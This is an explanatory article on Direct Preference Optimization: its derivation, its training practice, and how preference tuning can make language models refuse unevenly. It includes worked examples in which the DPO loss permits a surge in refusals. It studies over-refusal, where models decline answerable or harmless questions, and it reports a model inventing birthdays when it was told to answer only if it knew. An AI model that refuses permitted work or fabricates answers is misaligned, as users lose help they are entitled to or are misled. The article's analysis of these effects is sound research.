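# Direct Preference Optimization and uneven refusal in preference-tuned language models

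## Preference tuning, refusal and agreement between samples

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked better (the chosen response) and one marked worse (the rejected response). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers apply DPO late in a model's training to make it more helpful, less harmful or more accurate. Some of the responses in the pairs may be refusals, which raises the worry that the model will refuse unevenly. It might decline some questions it could answer, answer other similar questions, and decline still others in some runs but answer them in others.

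### Why one question gets several replies

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To produce a reply, software picks a token, appends it to the text, gets the next set of probabilities from the model, and repeats until it picks an end marker. In deployed models, the software usually samples, meaning it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Many different responses count as refusals, such as "I can't help with that" and "I'm not sure", and the chance of a refusal is the sum of their probabilities.

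In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January) when it should have declined to answer.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose the next token opens an answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. Temperature 1 leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Temperature 2 flattens them to 3 to 1, so a quarter of replies start as refusals, and temperature 0.5 sharpens them to 81 to 1. Greedy decoding, or "temperature 0", always takes the most probable token, so the refusal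 never appears even though its probability under the model is still 0.1.

Models mostly keep refusing the same prompts when the sampling temperature is raised. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, resampled the prompts that seven open models had refused under greedy decoding, using an extreme temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals. However, with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent reply that did not refuse.

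On a shared server, greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same prompt, although in principle it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Horace He of the AI lab Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on the open model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server's load varied. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism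 in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a response.

Many recent commercial models no longer let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards. Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* warn of possible errors on Claude Haiku 5.5 as well. Researchers who want to vary the temperature have to use other models, mostly open ones.

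### How refusals enter a model

Training usually runs in three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this alone produces confident errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a well-trained base model should get at least about a fifth of such birthdays wrong. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to reproduce example responses. The third stage is preference tuning, which includes DPO. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues attribute refusal to the stages after pretraining. They add that most of the datasets for those stages are proprietary, so outsiders seldom know how many refusals a commercial model was trained on.

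The older recipe for preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict the comparisons. If the reward model gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score *r(x, y)*, it puts the probability that people prefer response *a* to response *b* at σ(*r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)*), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximise

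$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' distributions are, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is partly meant to stop the policy from collapsing into a few canned responses, such as stock refusals. DPO keeps the comparisons and the reference model but trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

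### Two reasons to refuse, four outcomes

A refusal is any reply that declines to answer. A safety refusal declines because the request seems harmful, and an abstention declines because the model lacks the knowledge to answer or has low confidence in its answer. Von Recum and colleagues call these "should not" and "cannot" refusals and divide them into 16 categories. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for every refusal, including safety refusals. The narrower sense is more useful for studying DPO, because a dataset can reward one kind of refusal and leave out the other.

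Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts, each containing an unanswerable question and its answerable twin, and a harmful request and its harmless twin. For each kind of refusal, they took a model's internal activations on the prompt it should refuse, subtracted those on the twin, and averaged the differences to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

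A simple classifier that Son and colleagues trained to tell harmful requests from their harmless twins also separated unanswerable questions from their answerable twins with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the questions separated the requests with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Training that strengthens safety refusals might well affect abstentions too, and the reverse effect looks less likely. This is a guess based on the classifier results, because Son and colleagues did not test DPO. They also kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which excludes the borderline cases where such effects would matter most.

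Whatever the reason for refusing, a reply ends in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Factual question | Possibly harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | A true answer | Help with a harmless request |
| Answered wrongly | A false answer | Help with a harmful request |
| Rightly declined | "I don't know", where the model's answer would have been false | Refusal of a harmful request |
| Wrongly declined | "I don't know", where its answer would have been true | Refusal of a harmless request |

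The last row is over-refusal. A conservative model refuses more often than a stated baseline on the same questions, and whether this is good or bad depends on which rows the extra refusals fall in. For example, suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. After tuning, it declines 40 of them, 20 that it would have answered correctly and 20 that it would have answered wrongly. Its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 70% to 83%, but its number of correct answers falls from 70 to 50. A report that gives only the accuracy makes the tuning look like an improvement with no downside.

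Sorting replies into the rows takes judgement. To call an abstention wrong, an evaluator must use other samples or an earlier version of the model to infer what it would have said instead. Wrong answers can also be hard to identify. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact-match grading against a reference list fails valid answers missing from the list. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so developers who optimise for such benchmarks push models away from abstention.

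### Two kinds of unevenness

"Uneven refusal" can mean two quite different things. Take three questions that a model could answer correctly, and ask each one ten times.

- Question A gets an answer all ten times.
- Question B gets a refusal all ten times.
- Question C gets an answer six times and a refusal four times.

The difference between A and B shows unevenness across questions, while C shows unevenness within a single question. Sample consistency, the extent to which several responses to the same prompt agree, detects only the unevenness within C. Any two of the ten replies to A match on whether to refuse, as do any two replies to B, but only 21 of the 45 possible pairs of replies to C match. A model could always answer half of all questions, as it does A, and always refuse the other half, as it does B, for no apparent reason, and still have perfect sample consistency.

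Consistency is not good in itself. Training could make the model equally consistent by moving C from four refusals in ten to either ten or zero, but the first change would make it more conservative and the second less. Replies can also agree on whether to refuse but differ in content, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays.

Both patterns appear in real models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Another language model labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, and the rest received the same label every time. Consistency also varied by subject, which Larsen assigned by keyword. On average, the most common label covered 99% of the replies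 to requests about self-harm but only 57% of the replies to requests for copyrighted text.

Some of this wavering is labelling noise. The judging model gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5 7B's replies were word-for-word identical. Much of it also comes from the middle category, partial help. Counting partial help as refusal cuts the average share of wavering requests from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so the experiment shows that refusals waver but does not identify the cause.

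Rephrasing or retrying may get a user an answer to question C, but asking B again in the same words won't help. A user who sees a single "I don't know" can't tell whether the question is like B or C, and may reasonably conclude that the model lacks an answer it would have given on another try. With harmful requests, the risk is instead that a model that refuses once in a test might comply the next time.

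An evaluation that takes one sample per question also can't distinguish a model that always refuses half the questions from one that refuses every question half the time, since both show a refusal rate of about 50%. Greedy decoding can hide C altogether by making a 60–40 split look like a firm answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority label of five replies for 98.7% of requests under greedy decoding and for 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The greedy figure is higher mainly because greedy decoding hides disagreement that sampling reveals.

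### The claim as a chain

The argument for worrying about DPO has four steps, and it fails if any step is false. A dataset might contain many pairs in which "I don't know" is the chosen response and a wrong date is the rejected one.

1. The pairs change the loss, the number that training drives down. With these pairs, the loss falls when refusals gain on wrong dates.
2. The loss moves probability towards refusal, or away from it. This is less automatic than it sounds, because a loss that compares two responses does not settle how probable either one ends up, or what happens to all the responses outside the pair.
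3. The change spreads to held-out questions, meaning questions that training did not use. If it spreads patchily, it reaches question B and misses A.
4. Sampling exposes the result. Where the chance of refusal ends up near 0 or 1, the replies agree. Where it ends up in between, as at C, they split.

Some evidence contradicts the simple version of this account. In their survey, Wen and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues and by Brahman and colleagues (both 2024) in which SFT made models refuse too much and DPO was the remedy. Whether DPO makes a model more or less conservative therefore depends on the baseline, since a model can refuse more often after DPO than it did after pretraining but less often than it did after SFT. They also report a conflict over the third step. Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that learning to refuse carries over from one task to another, while Feng and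 colleagues (2024) found that such training generalises poorly across domains and models.

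## How DPO learns from pairs without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the RLHF objective, average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can in theory be solved exactly. The solution matches every reward function to one policy, so training can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

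### From rewards to a loss on the policy

The derivation starts from RLHF's formula for predicting preferences from rewards, which dates from 1952 and is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Here *r* is the true reward behind people's choices, which nobody observes:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of these probabilities. The derivation relies on this later.

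The KL divergence in RLHF's objective is itself an average over responses that the policy writes, so for one prompt the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Suppose π could be any probability distribution at all, and define a new one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

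The partition function Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward affects the policy. For example, a reference model might answer a question with probability 0.9 and refuse with probability 0.1, while the reward for refusing is one point higher than for answering. The best policy then refuses 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 99.96% with β = 0.1.

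Nobody can apply this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

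$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

The impossible sum has gone, and so has the reward. What remains describes people's preferences in terms of two language models, and a computer can calculate the probability that a language model gives to a particular response. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π\*, and adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising

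$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*y_w* is the chosen ("winning") response, *y_l* is the rejected ("losing") one, and 𝔼 is an average over the pairs in the dataset. Each log ratio is positive if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. β scales the difference between the two log ratios to give the margin *m*, and σ turns the margin into a predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response. The negative logarithm of that probability is near zero when the probability is near 100% and grows as it falls.

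The quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) replaces the reward, so it is called the implicit reward. The loss uses the probability of a response's tokens and not their meaning, so it treats a refusal like any other text.

### What one training step does

Training takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

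where r̂ is the implicit reward. Read aloud, it goes like this: push the probability of the chosen response up, push the probability of the rejected response down, and push harder on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Both pushes act on the same parameters and can interfere with each other, which is how likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen response itself, becomes possible.

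The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) determines how much weight each pair gets in the update. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight later drops to 0.12 if the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weighting. On a summarisation task, the resulting model filled its summaries with repetitions of the word "when".

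For example, suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the chosen response's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the rejected response's from 0.4 to 0.2.

- The log ratio of the chosen response is log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405.
- The log ratio of the rejected response is log(0.2/0.4) = −0.693.
- The difference is 1.099, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.110.
- The loss falls from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(0.110), about 0.640.

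The rejected response's probability has halved, but the loss has barely changed. The weight on the pair is still 0.473, so the next update is weighted almost as heavily as the first. The total probability of all responses outside the pair has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, and the loss would be the same whatever those responses were.

β also determines how far the policy must travel before the pushing eases. For the predicted preference to reach 90%, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of 9^(1/β). With β = 1 that is a factor of 9. With β = 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion, which sounds absurd but isn't, because the probability of a long response is a product of many token probabilities. If both responses have 200 tokens, a shift of 5% to 6% per token, upwards in one and downwards in the other, is enough.

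OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, describes a high β as making the model "more conservative", meaning that the model stays close to its previous behaviour, not that it refuses more often. A high β would therefore preserve the model's refusal habits after SFT, whether it refuses too much or seldom refuses. Because β also multiplies the whole gradient, a larger value does not make the first steps smaller, but it does make the gradient fade after the model has moved a shorter distance from the reference model.

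### Running DPO in practice

In the standard procedure, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the SFT model, asks people which is better, and minimises the loss on the resulting pairs. Rafailov and colleagues noted that most developers would prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from another model. When the SFT model behind the dataset is available, it serves as the reference model. When it isn't, they recommend first training a model to reproduce the chosen responses and using that as the reference, so that the responses in the pairs are at least plausible outputs for it. In its guide, OpenAI similarly recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses before DPO.

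For each pair, a training step needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Only the policy's parameters change. The policy generates no text during training, which is much of the reason DPO needs less compute than RLHF, where new responses have to be generated and scored throughout training. It also means that if the policy starts producing a kind of response that appears in no pair, ordinary DPO has no step that would reveal it.

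The settings that matter most are β, the learning rate (the size of each step), the number of pairs, and how many times training passes over them. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with 64 pairs per step and a learning rate of one millionth. Published values of β are not always comparable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models of the same name, gives a β of 5, but for a version of the loss that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. A β of 5 then acts like an ordinary β of 0.1 on a 50-token response and 0.001 on a 5,000-token response. With this loss, if a pair contains a one-line refusal and a long answer, each token of the refusal carries far more weight than each token of the answer.

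The Olmo team found that more training raised scores up to a point, which differed from task to task, and then lowered them. They therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to search over, along with the learning rate, and made a single pass through the data. One likely reason for the decline is that widening the margin between the chosen and rejected responses always lowers the loss. Most datasets contain each pair once, with a single label, so the best prediction for that pair alone is a 100% preference for the chosen response, which no finite margin reaches. In practice, the small learning rate and the early stop keep the policy near the reference model as much as β does.

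Training details unrelated to preferences can also affect the outcome of DPO. AMD, the chip maker, applied DPO to Instella-MoE, an open "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the experts. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that the first run converged normally but left the model less accurate than the SFT model it started from, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in a conventional model. The loss came from two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts and had been tuned for the much larger learning rates of earlier stages. With these mechanisms on, 54% of tokens went to a different top expert than before DPO. Turning them off reduced that to 5%, and the DPO stage then improved the quality of responses while preserving the model's reasoning. A change in refusals after DPO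 could likewise have a cause other than the preference pairs.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. They mainly compared it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. This was the most controlled task because an existing sentiment classifier supplied the "true" reward, so the experimenters could measure how much reward each method gained at a given distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO gained the most reward at every distance, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

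GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones written by people. Summaries from the DPO-trained model won about 61% of the comparisons at temperature 0, against 57% for PPO at its best temperature. PPO's win rate fell sharply at high temperatures, while DPO's did not. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

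The dialogue task used Pythia-2.8B and a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the dataset's chosen replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies, and it roughly matched a method that takes far more computation because it samples 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with RLHF is weak here because the only PPO-trained model the team could obtain did no better than the untuned base model.

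None of these experiments measured refusals. In the dialogue task, GPT-4 was instructed to compare replies only on helpfulness, although part of the dataset is about harmlessness.

### Who uses DPO now

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main components of a modern recipe. The most fully documented open models fit that description. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both went through the three stages in that order. The recipes for the best-known commercial models are unknown because their developers do not publish them, as Liu, Ranjan and colleagues point out.

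According to OpenAI's 2025 guide, customers could upload pairs and receive a model tuned with DPO. The guide recommended the method for tone, style and appropriateness, where several replies are acceptable but some are better, and advised against using it to teach a completely new task. It suggested thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, but its demonstration used only 500 to make a fictional company's support assistant more enthusiastic.

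The Olmo 3 pairs differ from those assumed in the original DPO derivation. For the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, the team took the chosen response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody compared the two responses, so the label records only which model wrote each one, on the assumption that the larger model's is usually better. About 6% of the 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets, and for those, whether a pair favours refusing depends on which of the two Qwen models refused. AMD used the same collection for Instella-MoE.

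The Olmo team published scores after each stage, so readers can separate the effect of DPO from that of the reinforcement learning after it. Each cell below gives the score after SFT and then after DPO. The team sampled at temperature 0.6.

| Model | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | PopQA (factual recall) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 57.6 → 62.7 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 20.8 → 24.7 | 65.8 → 67.7 |
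| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 66.2 → 70.7 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 33.1 → 37.0 | 64.8 → 65.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 7.2 → 20.4 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 16.5 → 20.7 | 89.5 → 89.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 8.2 → 23.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 23.7 → 28.5 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

The PopQA column is relevant to the worry that DPO makes models too conservative. DPO raised scores on this test of factual knowledge by about four or five points in all four models. A model that had started to decline many questions it could answer would tend to lose points. The result counts against the idea that DPO routinely makes models withhold what they know, but the evidence is indirect because the scores do not separate abstentions from wrong answers. The reinforcement learning stage then lowered all four scores, two of them to below the SFT level. Someone who compared only the SFT and final models could easily have blamed DPO for the loss.

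The safety scores moved by less than two points in three of the models and fell by 3.2 in the fourth.

### Which pairs work best

Researchers disagree about what makes a preference pair useful. The Olmo team followed *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. Their own results supported this. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made their Think model worse, so the model had nothing left to learn by imitating them. The same responses became useful again when the team paired each one with a much worse response.

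Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, used a separate reward model to sort several responses per prompt into five levels of quality, and trained on different combinations. They measured results mainly with a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, on which the SFT model scored 12.7. On the larger of their two datasets, when the rejected responses were always the worst, improving the chosen ones from "low" to "best" raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected responses while always choosing the best ones made much less difference, with scores between 33.6 and 36.5. In a further test, they kept the chosen responses identical and found that widening the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses added just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

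The two findings may be compatible. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the chosen responses were far better than what the starting model usually wrote. Plain SFT on them raised the score from 12.7 to 35.8, and a form of DPO that paired them with responses from the model in training reached only slightly more, 37.6. Pan and colleagues also proved that if β is small, the chosen responses are fixed, and the rejected ones come from the current policy, then the DPO gradient is approximately the SFT gradient plus a penalty for drifting. So DPO behaves much like imitation while imitation still works, and the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Once imitation stops working, as with Olmo 3 Think, the model can learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

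A large gap between the two responses in a pair is not sufficient either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared a mixed preference dataset with pairs written by a single strong model and a single weak one. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the mixed dataset raised the average over seven benchmarks by 3.18 points, while five strong–weak combinations raised it by 0.55 points on average and 1.32 at best. For their Instruct models, the Olmo team similarly added pairs drawn from a variety of models and judged by a language model, and found that these complemented the strong–weak pairs.

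The source of the responses also matters. Pan and colleagues mixed in on-policy responses, meaning ones sampled from the model being trained. A 10% share raised the chat score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. The researchers warn that too large a share can make training unstable.

These experiments all measured general ability. A response can be excellent by that standard and still be a bad guide to when a model should refuse, so the dataset rankings above may not hold for refusals.

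### What the theory guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, like the 5 points added to every response earlier. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy. They prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form β log(π / π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. DPO can therefore express any preferences that a separate reward model could. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover the possible responses, and training finds the minimum of the loss, DPO arrives at the same policy that ideal RLHF would.

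Real preferences violate the first of those conditions. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices, which is why OpenAI asks developers in its guide to keep the ordering of their pairs consistent. People also disagree with each other, for example about whether a borderline request deserves a refusal. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO treats all annotators as having the same preferences and so biases the model towards the majority's preferences.

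Pan and colleagues worked out where the loss leads when the Bradley–Terry model may not hold. Write π_w for the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l for the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose the two are drawn independently. Then the policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

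DPO favors a response according to how much more often it appears as chosen than as rejected, and the exponent 1/β magnifies any imbalance. Suppose that lists make up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, and that the reference model writes lists 10% of the time. For simplicity, treat all lists as one response and all other replies as another. With β = 1, the tuned model writes lists 30% of the time, the same rate as among the chosen responses. With β = 0.1, it writes about 81,000 lists for every reply in another form. A modest tendency in the data becomes a nearly absolute rule, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals. Actual training stops long before this minimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

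The coverage condition is the hardest to meet, because any dataset holds only a handful of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt. Pan and colleagues present a theorem that a training step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response could never have appeared in the data. Taken literally, this cannot be right for a language model, because probabilities must sum to 1. In the worked example, the chosen response gained 0.1 and the rejected one lost 0.2, so the other responses had to gain a total of 0.1. All responses also share the same parameters, so a change made for one will alter the rest. The theorem is more convincing as a claim that the data provide no information about whether the probability of a response outside the pairs should rise or fall, even though training may still change it.

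Prompts outside the dataset raise a similar problem. Rafailov and colleagues left open how a policy trained with DPO would behave outside its training distribution compared with one trained on an explicit reward model, which can score fresh responses to new prompts. In their only test of this, models tuned on Reddit posts summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, both at temperature 0. The researchers called this result initial evidence and asked for more comprehensive study. The test measured how well a skill transfers from one kind of text to another. It did not measure whether a habit of refusing transfers in the same way from the questions in the pairs to questions that only resemble them.

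## Where DPO moves probability, and when refusals gain or lose it

DPO can make a model refuse more often even when no preference pair contains a refusal. It can also weaken refusals when developers built the pairs to strengthen them. Both outcomes are possible because the loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may include refusals.

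### One loss, many policies

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer to a question probability 0.3, a wrong answer 0.5 and a refusal 0.2. The only pair prefers the correct answer to the wrong one, and β is 0.1. Here are two policies that training might end with:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refusal | Odds of correct to wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.693 |
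| Policy P | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.578 |
| Policy Q | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.562 |

For Q, the log ratio of the correct answer is log(0.10/0.3) = −1.10 and that of the wrong answer is log(0.01/0.5) = −3.91. The difference is 2.81, so the margin is 0.281 and the loss 0.562. Q refuses 89% of the time and gives the correct answer a third as often as the reference model did, yet its loss is lower than P's. Only the odds in the fifth column affect the loss, so a policy with probabilities 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.9989 would have the same loss as Q.

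Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. Their reference model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the chosen response, 0.2 to the rejected one and 0.5 to a third response. A policy that assigns them 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the chosen response has become less likely. The SFT loss on the chosen response would be zero only if that response had a probability of 1.

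These examples show which outcomes the loss permits, but they don't predict which one training will reach. In a very simple model that stores one independent score for each of the three responses and converts the scores to probabilities, each DPO step would raise the correct answer's score, lower the wrong answer's by the same amount and leave the refusal's unchanged. When the loss reached Q's value of 0.562, the probabilities would be about 0.79 for the correct answer, 0.08 for the wrong answer and 0.13 for the refusal, so the model would refuse less than before. In a real language model the scores aren't independent, because all the responses share parameters, so training can end up closer to Q.

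Pairs that include the refusal would remove the loophole. If a second pair prefers the correct answer to the refusal, the average loss is 0.615 for P and 0.697 for Q, so Q does worse than the untrained model. In practice, a model can word a refusal in thousands of ways and a pair contains only one, so this protection depends on the training generalizing to the others.

β does not necessarily prevent an outcome like Q, even though it comes from the RLHF penalty for drifting away from the reference model. That penalty covers every response and, before multiplication by β, is 0.43 for P and 1.18 for Q, so it would count heavily against Q's surge in refusals. But Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.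 Counting just the correct and wrong answers, the penalty is still 0.43 for P but −0.15 for Q, so it favors moving probability away from both answers. If some response outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the best policy under this second objective cuts both responses in the pair to 37% of their reference probability or less. The proof does not establish that DPO training reaches that policy.

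Pipano and colleagues also designed SquaredPO, a loss without this bonus, in which the effective β for a response grows as its probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and found that SquaredPO reduced likelihood displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability separately. Then some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss put nearly all probability on responses absent from the data. The choice of β can slow the approach to such a policy, but no value of β rules it out.

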